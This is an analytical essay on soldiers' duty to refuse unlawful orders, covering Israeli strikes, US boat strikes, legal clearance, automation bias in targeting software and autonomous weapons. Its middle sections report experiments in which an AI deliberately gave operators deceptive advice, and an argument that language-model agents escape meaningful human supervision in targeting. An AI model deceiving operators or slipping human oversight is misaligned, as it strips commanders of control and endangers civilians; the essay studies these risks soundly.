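In January 2003, a junior intelligence officer refused to take part in an Israeli attack. Bombers had killed 23 people in Tel Aviv the day before, and two Israeli helicopters were waiting to retaliate. His task was to report when people were entering a building. According to the order, the army had chosen this method to cause as many casualties as possible. He concluded that innocent people would probably die and that the order was manifestly illegal. He did not send the information, even after the unit's commander directly ordered him to, and the army had to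 cancel the attack.

The officer's case shows that a soldier can recognise an unlawful order by reasoning from a desk, since he had not seen anyone in the building. The army moved him to an administrative post with its chief lawyer's approval. The head of his unit told its soldiers that none of them could refuse an order as illegal, because military intelligence was "not directly involved in hurting Palestinians", and that only pilots and other combatants could decide not to attack. But the pilots said they lacked the information to judge. On these accounts, the intelligence soldiers knew most about a strike but had no right to refuse it.

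In a night strike on 9 May 2023, Israeli aircraft bombed the homes of three Islamic Jihad commanders, killing them and ten civilians, including three children. Just Security's *The Legal Takeover of the Manifestly Unlawful Order Doctrine in Israel* recounts the public argument among Israelis over what pilots should do when given such an order. Eli Bachar, a former chief legal adviser to Israel's internal security service, wrote that the order was marked by black flags, the Israeli legal metaphor for manifest illegality, because commanders did not deny having known that around ten civilians would die. His view implies that the pilots should have refused the order even though military lawyers had approved it.

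Ran Goren, a retired general and fighter pilot, had rejected that view in an article a few days before Bachar's. He argued that pilots don't know everything that goes into a decision to strike and can't be expected to look for a black flag over each mission. He is right that a pilot seldom has the facts to judge proportionality. But an army could tell its crews how many civilians it expected to kill and why it thought the attack justified those deaths, so pilots lack these facts partly because the army chooses not to share them.

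Goren also thought a pilot's conscience would alert him to a true black flag without his having to look for it. This is less convincing, because a pilot who sees only a roof through a sight has little to be revolted by. Under Goren's approach, he would refuse only an attack so appalling that he recognised it as such without being told much about it.

Goren thought pilots could trust their orders only while military lawyers were able to stop unlawful ones. He defended the many reserve pilots who were then threatening to stop serving because the government planned to weaken the Supreme Court. He argued that military lawyers can stop an unlawful order partly because they can warn commanders that it would not survive in court. If the court lost its power, pilots could no longer assume that anybody had properly examined their orders. On this view, a pilot need not judge every target, but he does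 have to notice when the lawyers can no longer block an unlawful order.

### The American boat strikes

Before September 2001, American officials urged Israel to stop its targeted killings. Afterwards the United States adopted the practice, and The Intercept (2018) reports that President Obama's Justice Department justified drone strikes with legal arguments that Israeli military lawyers had helped to develop. A later American campaign has raised sharper questions about legal approval. On 2 September 2025, American forces killed 11 people in an attack on a boat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said was carrying drugs. Such strikes had killed at least 246 people by 30 November 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea*.

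Police may not kill people merely because they suspect them of smuggling drugs, but in an armed conflict soldiers may attack enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat. President Trump says that the United States is in an armed conflict with Latin American cartels, and his administration also defends the strikes as self-defence. But self-defence concerns when a country may resort to force and doesn't settle whom its forces may kill. Just Security found that the White House confused these two questions in its own statement. The Rio Times' *US Strike Kills Six on Caribbean Boat* (2026) reports that Ben Saul, a United Nations expert on human rights and counterterrorism, considers the killings unlawful and thinks they "plausibly constitute crimes against humanity".

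A drone operator or pilot is badly placed to decide whether his country is legally at war with a cartel, so he depends heavily on government lawyers. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice the rest of the executive branch treats as binding, addressed the question in a classified opinion. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Argue Trump Orders Have 'Murdered Over 210 Civilians'*, a report from an outlet critical of the strikes, dates the opinion to July 2025. It also quotes the Center for Constitutional Rights, one of the groups suing for the opinion's release, as saying that the document reportedly claims to protect those who authorised or carried out the strikes from prosecution. The government told a federal judge in New York that the opinion contains classified information and that executive privilege lets the government withhold it.

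The opinion is secret, so outsiders know its reasoning only from press reports. Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. is still killing people at sea. It must explain why*, cites a Politico report that administration lawyers treat the drugs, not the people on board, as the target. Even if the cocaine were a military objective, anyone on the boat who was not a fighter would count as a civilian, and an attacker would have to consider whether the civilian deaths would be excessive.

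An opinion of this kind can't bind a court, but it could make a later prosecution much less likely. In 2009 the Obama administration declined to prosecute CIA interrogators who had stayed within the Justice Department's earlier advice on torture. But even if someone deciding whether to fire is promised that he won't be prosecuted, the killing may still be unlawful. If he hasn't seen the opinion, he also can't check whether its reasoning applies to the boat in front of him.

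The first attack also raised a narrower question that doesn't depend on whether there is a war. Two men survived the first strike, and American forces killed them with a second. A source told CBS News that the men were trying to climb back onto the boat. Turse (2025), in *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly*, reported that Admiral Frank Bradley consulted his command's top lawyer before ordering the second strike. An anonymous lawmaker said Bradley had told Congress in a closed session that the lawyer considered the strike lawful and that nobody in the room objected, according to NextShark's summary of that report, *Military lawyer’s role in Caribbean strike comes under scrutiny*.

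IHL forbids attacks on shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting. Courts after both world wars treated this as a rule any sailor should know, and the Pentagon's Law of War Manual gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. The Defense Department and several Republican members of Congress reply that the two men may still have been in the fight. The public record doesn't show what the lawyer knew or exactly what the advice was. But if the lawmaker's account is accurate, a legal opinion settled the question even in a case the military uses to teach soldiers when to refuse. The strikes took place over about 45 minutes, so the people in the room had time to object. Distance can't fully explain their silence, because they could see the men on video.

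### Lawyers who can be removed

Legal clearance protects people from unlawful attacks only if a lawyer can refuse it. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the most senior lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and said he didn't want them to be roadblocks to the president's orders. Human Rights Watch's *New Questions on September US Boat Strike* (2026) says the administration has also loosened its guidance on complying with the law, and cites public reports that officials sidelined the concerns of a senior military lawyer and others about the boat strikes. Human Rights Watch is not a neutral observer, since it regards the strikes as extrajudicial executions, but the dismissals are not in dispute.

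American law forbids Defense Department officials to interfere with the independent legal advice that military lawyers give to commanders, but it is harder to stop a government from replacing the lawyers. A successor who has seen why his predecessor lost the job may approve a doubtful operation without being asked. The soldier who receives the order is still told that it has legal clearance, and cannot easily tell that the clearance has become less reliable.

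### The dispute over refusing orders

On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or the intelligence services released a video for serving personnel. Courthouse News' *Pentagon bid to censure Mark Kelly takes heavy fire at DC Circuit* quotes them as saying "You can refuse illegal orders" and "You must refuse illegal orders." They did not identify any particular order as illegal. Trump called the video seditious behaviour, "punishable by DEATH". Law&Crime's *Astounded judges force DOJ lawyer to concede* reports that a federal prosecutor opened a criminal investigation into the six, but a grand jury refused to indict them.

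Hegseth also tried to punish one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, by censuring him and starting proceedings that could have reduced his retirement rank and pay. On 12 February 2026 Judge Richard Leon blocked this, finding that it probably violated Kelly's right to free speech. The government appealed. Reason's *D.C. Circuit Seems Disinclined To Let Pete Hegseth Punish a Senator* (2026) explains that the government relied on a 1974 Supreme Court decision. That decision upheld the punishment of Captain Howard Levy, an Army doctor who had urged soldiers to disobey orders to deploy during the Vietnam War.

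At the hearing in May, two of the three appeal judges doubted that the two cases were alike. Levy was on active duty and had encouraged soldiers to refuse deployment, whereas Kelly was retired and had repeated what military academies teach about illegal orders. The government's lawyer conceded that Kelly had never told anyone to disobey a lawful order, but said Hegseth had inferred that message from Kelly's other statements. These statements included his criticism of the boat strikes, according to Mountain Media News' *Whether Sen. Mark Kelly advised ‘disobedience’ to service members*. The lawyer also accepted that an academy instructor could properly teach cadets about refusing illegal orders. The appeal was still pending in mid-September, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026).

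Neither side in Kelly's case disputes the duty to refuse a clearly illegal order, and the judges don't have to decide whether the boat strikes are lawful. Their ruling may affect how freely retired officers can discuss the subject. It will be of little practical use to a serving pilot who has doubts about a strike, because a general reminder that he may refuse illegal orders doesn't help him decide whether to obey an order that the Justice Department has approved.

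Two other lawsuits concern the strikes directly. Freedom Bunker's *Boat Strikes Are Back* (2026) reports that the families of two Trinidadian men killed in October 2025 have sued in Massachusetts. Ecuadorian fishermen have sued in Pittsburgh over an alleged drone attack in March 2026 that severely burned two of them. Ecuador's navy had reportedly inspected their boat a few hours earlier and found no contraband. Congress has questioned officials about the survivors of the first strike, and some members have demanded the unedited video. But Congress has not authorised a war against the cartels or stopped the campaign. In October 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a resolution to end it.

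In March 2026 General Francis Donovan, the head of Southern Command, told Congress that boat strikes "aren't the answer". Duffy counts at least nine more strikes in the following weeks, which the military said were carried out at Donovan's direction. Donovan may have meant only that strikes alone would not end the drug trade, so his remark doesn't show that he thought them illegal. Maurer (2026), who regards the strikes as illegal, considers how a future administration could decide whom to prosecute in *How to Choose Which Military Members to Hold Accountable*. Junior personnel have the best claim to have relied on legal approval in good faith. A general who can question the lawyers, ask to see their reasoning and resign has much less excuse for leaving the judgement to them.

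## How machine recommendations can replace the operator's judgement

A lawyer who clears a strike and a pilot who carries it out both depend on somebody else's account of the target, and software now helps to produce that account. A decision-support system formally leaves the decision to attack to the operator, but the operator may know only part of the case. The screen may not show a crucial fact, the queue of targets may leave no time to think, or the operator may have got used to accepting whatever the machine recommends. These problems often occur together, but solving one would not necessarily solve the others.

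### Divided tasks

Suppose software flags a phone because it often contacts the phones of known fighters. One analyst confirms who owns the phone, another finds his house, and a third estimates that six other people live there. An officer then approves the strike. But the man repairs motorcycles, and the fighters are his customers. All four people may have done their jobs well, but the analyst who identified him assumed the software had established that he was a fighter, and the other three assumed she had checked.

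Armies divided the work of identifying and attacking targets among different people long before they had software to recommend targets. In Israel, the soldiers who knew most about a target were not the ones who could refuse to attack it, according to their commander. Software can widen this gap between knowledge and the power to refuse by adding a conclusion that everybody relies on but nobody in the chain can explain. An officer can ask an analyst why she thinks a man is a fighter, and may notice if she hesitates, but a score from software often comes without reasons.

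No single officer can translate an intercepted call, read a thermal image and estimate a blast radius. Dividing these tasks may also catch more errors, because each person checks something different. That benefit disappears if each person assumes that someone else has done the checking. Most experiments on machine advice test one person at one screen, so the evidence that people make this assumption comes mainly from real cases.

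### What the operator can see

An operator can judge only the information she receives. If her screen shows only a name, a photograph and a score of 94 percent, she can't tell whether the score comes from a recorded order to fire a rocket or from a phone that once passed through a suspect neighbourhood. Even accurate information may not help if the display makes it hard to find.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft and controls the ship's missiles, correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But crew members told the captain it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. One of them had reported a military code, probably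 because his equipment was still pointed at the airport and picked up a different aircraft on the ground.

The large displays in the control room showed where the aircraft was but not whether it was climbing. To find out, an operator had to compare successive altitude readings on a small separate screen. The captain relied on what his crew called out, and he had only a few minutes to decide. The Navy's investigation concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that under stress the crew may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.

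*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of how soldiers use machine advice, describes the Vincennes as a case of people wrongly rejecting a machine's output, and says that Aegis identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew overrode it. This goes too far, because Aegis supplied data from which the crew had to work out what the aircraft was. They misread the data, and nobody on board seems to have consciously overruled the machine. The case does show that a person with largely correct information and full power to hold fire can still make a disastrous judgement.

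### Speed and volume

Kahn and colleagues cite research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which twenty people using the Maven targeting system performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than two thousand people had in the 2003 Iraq war. If a hundredth of the staff handle the same number of targets, each person must rely on software for much of the work that colleagues used to do, and far fewer people are in a position to notice a mistake. The remaining staff may still examine targets as carefully as before, since the software may have replaced mostly clerical work.

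Instant advice may also stop people from thinking for themselves. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), operators who received instant, truthful advice from an AI gave the right answer 87.1 percent of the time. When the instant advice was deceptive and the workload was high, their accuracy fell to 50.2 percent. The accuracy of simulated teams of eight fell from 99 percent to about 74. A group usually outperforms its members because they make different mistakes, but here the same false cue misled many members at once. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025) makes the same point about group decisions in virtual-reality drone teams. Adding reviewers helps much less if they have all seen the same bad recommendation.

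These figures can't show how much of the harm came from speed, because the slower comparison AI was also more accurate and the researchers deliberately made the machine deceive people in both cases. Even without the experiment, it is plausible that speed makes errors harder to notice. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, an essay on fighter pilots who supervise drones, gives the example of a drone that rapidly lists targets for a pilot to choose from. One is a wrongly labelled civilian aircraft, an error that a busy pilot might easily miss.

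Sometimes an operator has no time, for instance when a missile is heading for the ship. But commanders also create time pressure by deciding how many targets they want each day. If a man sleeps in the same house every night, the operator can usually spend another hour finding out who he is.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequately checking it against other information. It can lead someone to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a danger because the machine gave no alert.

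In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew. Ten days later another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In both cases the Patriot system had mistaken the aircraft for an incoming missile. The British inquiry found that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and continued because established practice favoured the automatic settings. The crews therefore trusted the machine partly because the army had taught them to, and an operator who doubted the display would have had to act against his training within seconds.

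*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on how far people defer to a machine whose advice is worthless. The researchers asked participants to imagine that they were operating an armed drone, and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images, one after another, for about two thirds of a second each. A symbol on each image showed whether it contained enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

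| | Laboratory experiment (135 people) | Online experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the online experiment, participants were less accurate than chance after the robot disagreed with them. Most of their first answers were right, so a random objection was more likely to make them abandon a correct answer than an incorrect one. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their identification in 65.1 percent of cases even when the robot was a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box. They deferred more often if they rated the robot as intelligent, and less often if they had first identified the people in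 the image as civilians.

Participants had some reason to follow the robot. They were only about 55 percent confident in their first answers, thought the robot was good at the task, could not look at the symbol again, and never learned whether they or the robot had been right. The experiments therefore show how readily people trust a machine when they cannot check it, which is slightly different from showing that they neglect checks they could make.

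Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries using a task with answers that could be checked. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, which was sometimes wrong, and most could change their answer. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those with moderate knowledge and 16 percent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer can be correct, so these figures measure how much people rely on advice, not how often they rely on it wrongly.

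To examine errors directly, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see all the features they needed, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of cases, against 9 percent for the public. These percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. Considering only wrong advice and adjusting for other differences, Kahn and colleagues estimated the rates at 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

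This is encouraging for armies, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain it. But the cadets were volunteers from a single course, and they took the test three years after the public did, by which time AI was much more familiar. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, knowledge of AI and skill at the task, but they couldn't separate the effect of West Point training from the effect of those three years.

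The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent) rather than still in testing (4.6 percent). That is sensible if the description is accurate, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An army that overstated how well it had tested its software would mislead careful officers in the same way.

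People in Holbrook's experiments deferred far more often than those in the aircraft task, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Holbrook's percentages count only cases where the machine contradicted the participant, while those for the aircraft task also include people who had already made the same mistake as the AI. Still, part of the difference is probably because participants in the aircraft task could compare the picture with a guide. Operators who can recheck the evidence have some protection against bad advice.

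More accurate software can make operators less likely to catch its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors from over-relying on an aid when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Someone who has seen the machine get 200 targets right has little reason to examine the next one closely. Trusting the machine may even produce fewer mistakes overall than second-guessing it, but the operator then adds nothing to the decision when the machine is wrong.

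### Advice and felt responsibility

Machine advice may also affect how responsible people feel. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) tried a task for studying this on 31 officer cadets at the Royal Military Academy of Belgium. Each cadet played a drone operator viewing a grid of friendly units that sometimes included one enemy. Leaving the enemy alone would lead to five friendly deaths, while attacking might kill more if friendly units were close by. Depending on the round, the cadets received a recommendation, processed information about the risk, or no help.

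In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets in a similar task worked with an aggressive AI, a conservative AI or no AI. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult rounds. They also said they felt less responsible with either AI, even though they made the choices themselves.

Their sense of agency, as measured by time estimates, didn't fall in the same way and was stronger in the morally difficult rounds. *Working with an online artificial partner enhances implicit and reduces explicit sense* (2026) describes a similar split in two online experiments. People who believed that an artificial partner might act in a shared task said they had less control, while the time measure indicated more agency. The time measure is too disputed to settle whether these people felt less agency. Their statements are easier to interpret,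 but people may also say they feel less responsible because they can share the blame with an adviser.

Other evidence suggests that people don't simply hand their moral decisions to a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants often doubted that a robot could understand morality, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None said they had followed the advice blindly, but people who have done so are unlikely to say so and may not know it. Someone might also distrust a machine's opinion about whether a strike is right but accept its claim that the man in the house is a fighter, and accepting that claim could affect the outcome more.

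These experiments are good evidence that bad advice can change people's answers about whom to kill, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often this happens in war. The participants were students, cadets and members of the public who used an unfamiliar system for a short time. Their answers killed no one, and no commander was pressing them to finish the day's list. A targeting officer may use the same software every day for months, and might learn where it fails or stop checking it. The officer may also be able to request another drone flight over the house, which Holbrook's participants could not do.

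### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Their main sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said the army had checked a sample and found that about 10 percent of the names were wrong, but approved the system for widespread use anyway. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly checking that the target was a man.

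The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing information from different intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both accounts agree that Lavender exists and that the army used it in intelligence work. The evidence for the error rate and the 20-second reviews is anonymous testimony from six officers. That is stronger evidence than one officer's account, but the six may have known only their own units' practice, and the army hasn't published records that would let outsiders check their claims.

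Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They attribute how the army used Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. But if commanders accept a low level of confidence and the rules allow an attack on anyone above a certain score, an analyst who doubts a particular name may have no grounds for rejecting it. In that case, the rules have replaced her judgement, even if she has no automation bias.

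The reported figures can illustrate how much a short review might accomplish, but this is not an estimate of what happened in Gaza. If a list of 1,000 names includes 100 wrong ones and one reviewer spends 20 seconds on each name, the review takes about 5.6 hours.

| Share of the wrong names caught | Wrong names removed | Wrong names left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| One tenth | 10 | 90 |
| Half | 50 | 50 |
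| Nine tenths | 90 | 10 |

Nobody has published the share of errors that reviewers catch, and it depends heavily on what they check. A reviewer who checks only that the target is male can remove a woman from the list, but will miss every male teacher or shopkeeper whom the software has mistaken for a fighter. A second reviewer may not help much. If the list has 100 wrong names and two reviewers each catch half of them independently, 25 remain, but if they look at the same screen and miss the same errors, 50 remain.

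One reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of 1,000 names would need about 167 hours, but twenty reviewers could finish in a little over eight. An army that allows 20 seconds per name has therefore usually made a choice about staffing and pace.

### Targeting in the 2026 Iran war

In the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to give senior commanders information for decisions within minutes, work that had once taken hours or days. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a Bloomberg report from March, say such software was key to how American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time. This is reasonably good evidence that the military used AI on a large scale and that this saved time. It doesn't show how long anyone spent on a typical target, how many recommendations officers rejected, or how often the software was wrong.

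The most serious allegation concerns the bombing of an Iranian school. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Davidovic (2026) cites a New York Times report of 11 March that a preliminary investigation had found the United States at fault for the strike, and an NBC News report that Democrats had asked the Pentagon about the role of AI. One website said that AI had "likely caused" the bombing and put the death toll at 175.

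The finding that the United States was at fault is much better supported than the claim about AI. Software might have put the school on a list, but so might a human analyst, or someone might have failed to update an old map. To tell these apart, investigators would need records of what the software recommended, what information it used and what the people who approved the strike saw. Without those records, the strike can't be used as proof that a machine recommendation replaced anyone's judgement.

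### Agents that decide what to look for

Davidovic argues that agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, take over more of the operator's work than existing systems do. Such an agent receives a goal in ordinary language, plans the steps, uses other tools to carry them out and repeats the process until it has met the goal. For example, a commander might ask it which of several trucks contains a hostage. The agent would choose which cameras to consult, detect a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes in images from three of them, and report the most likely truck.

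She says this moves initiative and interpretation away from people. The agent decides what further information to collect and when to ask a human. It also interprets conflicting reports. If a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted message suggests more trucks than either, the agent decides what the discrepancy means. It also breaks the commander's goal into smaller goals and may change their order as the situation develops, partly based on its memory of earlier missions.

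She argues that human judgement about a strike is worth insisting on only if it helps explain the outcome. The way someone combines and interprets intelligence largely explains why one target is hit and another is not. If an agent does this instead, people no longer supply that part of the explanation, so in her view a human approval at the end is "window dressing".

Davidovic considers three objections:

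- People exercise judgement when they design and test the agent. She replies that an agent which keeps revising its plan soon takes the outcome too far from anything its developers intended.
- People could supervise the agent as it works. She replies that it processes too much information for a person to follow, so the supervisor would need another AI, which would do its own interpreting.
- A person still makes the final decision to attack. She compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police withheld a video that proved his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but what the police left out explains the mistake.

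The prosecutor example shows how a selective display can defeat an honest decision-maker. But the police officers in that example are people, and commanders have always depended on what human staff chose to tell them. If relying on someone else's selection were enough to make a decision empty, most generals' decisions would be empty. Davidovic could answer that human analysts exercise judgement, so replacing them with an agent removes judgement from that part of the process. That is a real loss, but the commander's remaining judgement still has value because it can change the outcome, as when he learns that eight children live in a house and refuses to bomb it.

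She also claims more than she needs to about initiative. She says that the language model would have to process even a fixed rule about when to consult a human, and might interpret it in its own way. Yet she later recommends some controls that the model doesn't interpret. Engineers could, for example, prevent any name from entering a target list until a person had opened the underlying evidence. If such controls work, the agent doesn't need to decide when to ask. It would still decide which evidence to collect, so her concern about interpretation is stronger than her concern about initiative.

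It is also unclear how far armies have adopted such agents. Davidovic's main example is Anduril's Lattice, which combines data from many sensors and can direct weapons, but she acknowledges that no public evidence shows that it runs on a language-model agent. Her evidence about military intentions is stronger. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon promises to develop agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and its innovation unit then offered a 100-million-dollar prize for software that lets people command groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language. Davidovic does not test how officers work with an agent, so her paper is best read as a warning about where these plans could lead.

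### When the machine is right and the operator is wrong

Machine advice can help because people can judge badly when they are tired or frightened, and they see what they expect to see. Salatino and colleagues review laboratory studies in which automated aids helped people notice relevant signals, make fewer errors in complex situations and reach correct decisions sooner, with less mental workload. They also note that systems that recommend a decision tend to help most when they are right and do most damage when they are wrong.

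Even in Holbrook's laboratory experiment, deferring to the robot would have improved accuracy if its advice had been reliable. Participants' first answers were wrong 27.9 percent of the time. If the robot had objected to every wrong answer and to no correct ones, and participants had changed their minds as often as they actually did, their accuracy would have risen from 72 percent to about 88. Deference helps or harms depending on the quality of the advice, which the participants had no way to judge.

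Operators can also kill people by ignoring correct advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, and conclude that unjustified distrust was far more common than automation bias. Those figures are probably much too high, because the totals suggest that they include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. But some participants kept a wrong answer after receiving correct advice, and an officer who does the same might bomb a building that the software has correctly identified as a clinic.

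This argument supports using software to check facts more strongly than it supports letting software supply the target. A false warning that children may be in a building usually delays the attacker, whereas a false report that a fighter is inside may lead to a family being killed. Better facts don't settle whether a strike is worth the deaths it will cause, but they can give a frightened person a reason to hesitate. On the Vincennes, a clear alert that the aircraft was climbing would have contradicted what the crew was telling the captain, while leaving the decision with him.

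## Whether a weapon that decides for itself is the complete automaton

A targeting officer who has accepted two hundred recommendations in a row can still reject the next one, but with an autonomous weapon, nobody is in that position. The weapon seems to fit the definition of an automaton soldier perfectly. It doesn't judge whether a killing is right or whose act it is, and it can't refuse to kill unless somebody has built it to.

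A landmine meets the definition just as well. *Double Elevation* (Kalpouzos, 2020), an article on technology and the law of war, notes that a mine engages its targets with full autonomy, although it can't move and has hardly any cognitive capacity. Few people would blame a mine for its lack of judgement. *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023), which defends autonomous weapons, argues that even a sophisticated one doesn't decide anything, because it carries out targeting rules that people gave it. On this view, when the weapon kills, the people who chose what kinds of person and object it would attack have decided to kill.

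Heller is right that human decisions lie behind every such weapon, but people make those decisions in advance and about types of target. An engineer who programs a weapon in March to attack tanks has not considered a tank that drives through a column of refugees in June. The commander who launches the weapon in June knows more, but he also has to decide before the tank appears. Critics of autonomous weapons disagree about what is lost when people decide in advance.

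### The duty to consider each case

Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, compare the soldier with a government official. An official who grants licences has to consider each application, and may not commit himself beforehand to refusing them all. They argue that a soldier deciding whether to kill has a similar duty, which a machine can't fulfil. Lieblich (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, a talk he gave at the Geneva meetings on these weapons, built the argument in steps:

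1. Most wars now pit a state against armed groups, often in failing states where no accountable government protects the civilians. The attacking state holds power over those civilians much as a government does, so it owes them some of the duties that governments owe the people they rule.
2. Among these is a duty to exercise discretion. Whoever holds the power must consider each decision in the light of its purpose and of the rights and interests of the people it affects.
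3. In an attack, the duty lasts until the final moment before somebody pulls the trigger. Lieblich finds support for this in the first Additional Protocol of 1977, which requires "constant care" to spare civilians.
4. An autonomous weapon follows algorithms that people wrote beforehand. It can't reflect on its own reasoning, so it can't exercise true discretion.
5. An army that leaves the final decision to such a weapon has tied its own hands in advance. That is arbitrary, even if the attack turns out well.

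Lieblich gives two reasons for the duty. Considering a person's own case shows respect for that person. It also leads to better decisions in the long run, because nobody can foresee every situation. He asks whether states would accept such weapons where their own citizens might be hurt. He notes that a 1995 European directive already gave people a right not to be subject to legal decisions based solely on automated processing.

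One authority he cites is British Oxygen v. Minister of Technology, a British case about gas cylinders. The ministry gave grants for industrial equipment but refused them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than four million pounds on cylinders at about £20 each, and received nothing for them. The House of Lords ruled for the ministry, holding that a department may follow a general rule provided it is willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

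Administrative law therefore lets officials decide by rule, which makes it harder to call every pre-programmed decision arbitrary. The proviso about listening is more of a problem for an autonomous weapon. Suppose a farmer carries a long pipe across a field, and the weapon's designers never thought of irrigation. He has something new to say but can't tell the weapon. He couldn't tell a bomber crew either, though they might work out what the pipe was for.

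Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that the programmers exercised discretion when they wrote the software. Lieblich answers that they did so at the wrong time, since the duty applies during the attack. He doesn't think the commander who deploys the weapon can solve the problem either. If she can't predict what the weapon will do, she hasn't really considered the case. If she can predict it exactly, the weapon must be too simple to meet the complex standards of IHL. If she can adjust it until the last minute, it may not be autonomous. He says that programming the weapon to freeze in complex situations doesn't help, because recognising that a situation is complex takes discretion.

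But a simple, predictable weapon could be lawful if it attacks only large warships in a stretch of ocean with no other shipping. Lieblich argues that some discretion is necessary even where only combatants are present. People commonly justify killing enemy soldiers by the threat they pose, but a soldier who is badly wounded or surrendering no longer poses one, so somebody has to check for this. The argument is convincing for infantry but less so for a warship under way with its radar on.

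Wood (2025) argues that the principle of distinction regulates how armies use weapons, so it limits when and where they may deploy autonomous ones but can't support a blanket ban. This conclusion fits the warship better. It doesn't refute Lieblich's separate duty of discretion, but it suggests that the duty should depend on the setting.

The comparison with government also fits some wars better than others. In 2016 Lieblich expected advanced armies to use autonomous weapons mainly against armed groups in failing states. Russia isn't governing Ukrainian soldiers in any ordinary sense when it uses a drone to hunt them at the front.

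### What an order is for

Bassok (2020), in *The Soldier as an Autonomous Weapon*, argues that Lieblich and Benvenisti have misunderstood what an order is. He relies on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of orders as "exclusionary reasons". Ordinary reasons count for or against an action, as rain counts in favour of taking an umbrella. An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on some of those ordinary reasons. In Raz's example, an officer orders a soldier called Jeremy to take and use a tradesman's van. A friend gives Jeremy strong arguments against doing so. Jeremy concedes that the friend may be right but says it makes no difference, because a subordinate has to obey even a mistaken order.

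If Raz is right, a soldier under orders lacks the discretion that Lieblich and Benvenisti attribute to him. His commander has already exercised it, and the order exists so that the soldier need not exercise it again. Bassok points out that criminal law treats soldiers accordingly. A soldier may escape punishment for obeying an order that would never have survived review under administrative law. He must disobey only a manifestly unlawful order, which he can recognise without an administrative lawyer's tests. Bassok concludes that the difference between a soldier and an autonomous weapon is emotion, which is consistent with his emotion-based test of unlawful orders.

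Bassok supports this by pointing to the growing use of legal clearance. If lawyers checked every order against the standards of administrative law before any soldier received it, Lieblich and Benvenisti would have to say that no difference remained between the soldier and the weapon. Bassok thinks a difference would clearly remain, because the soldier might still be revolted by what he sees and refuse to carry out the order.

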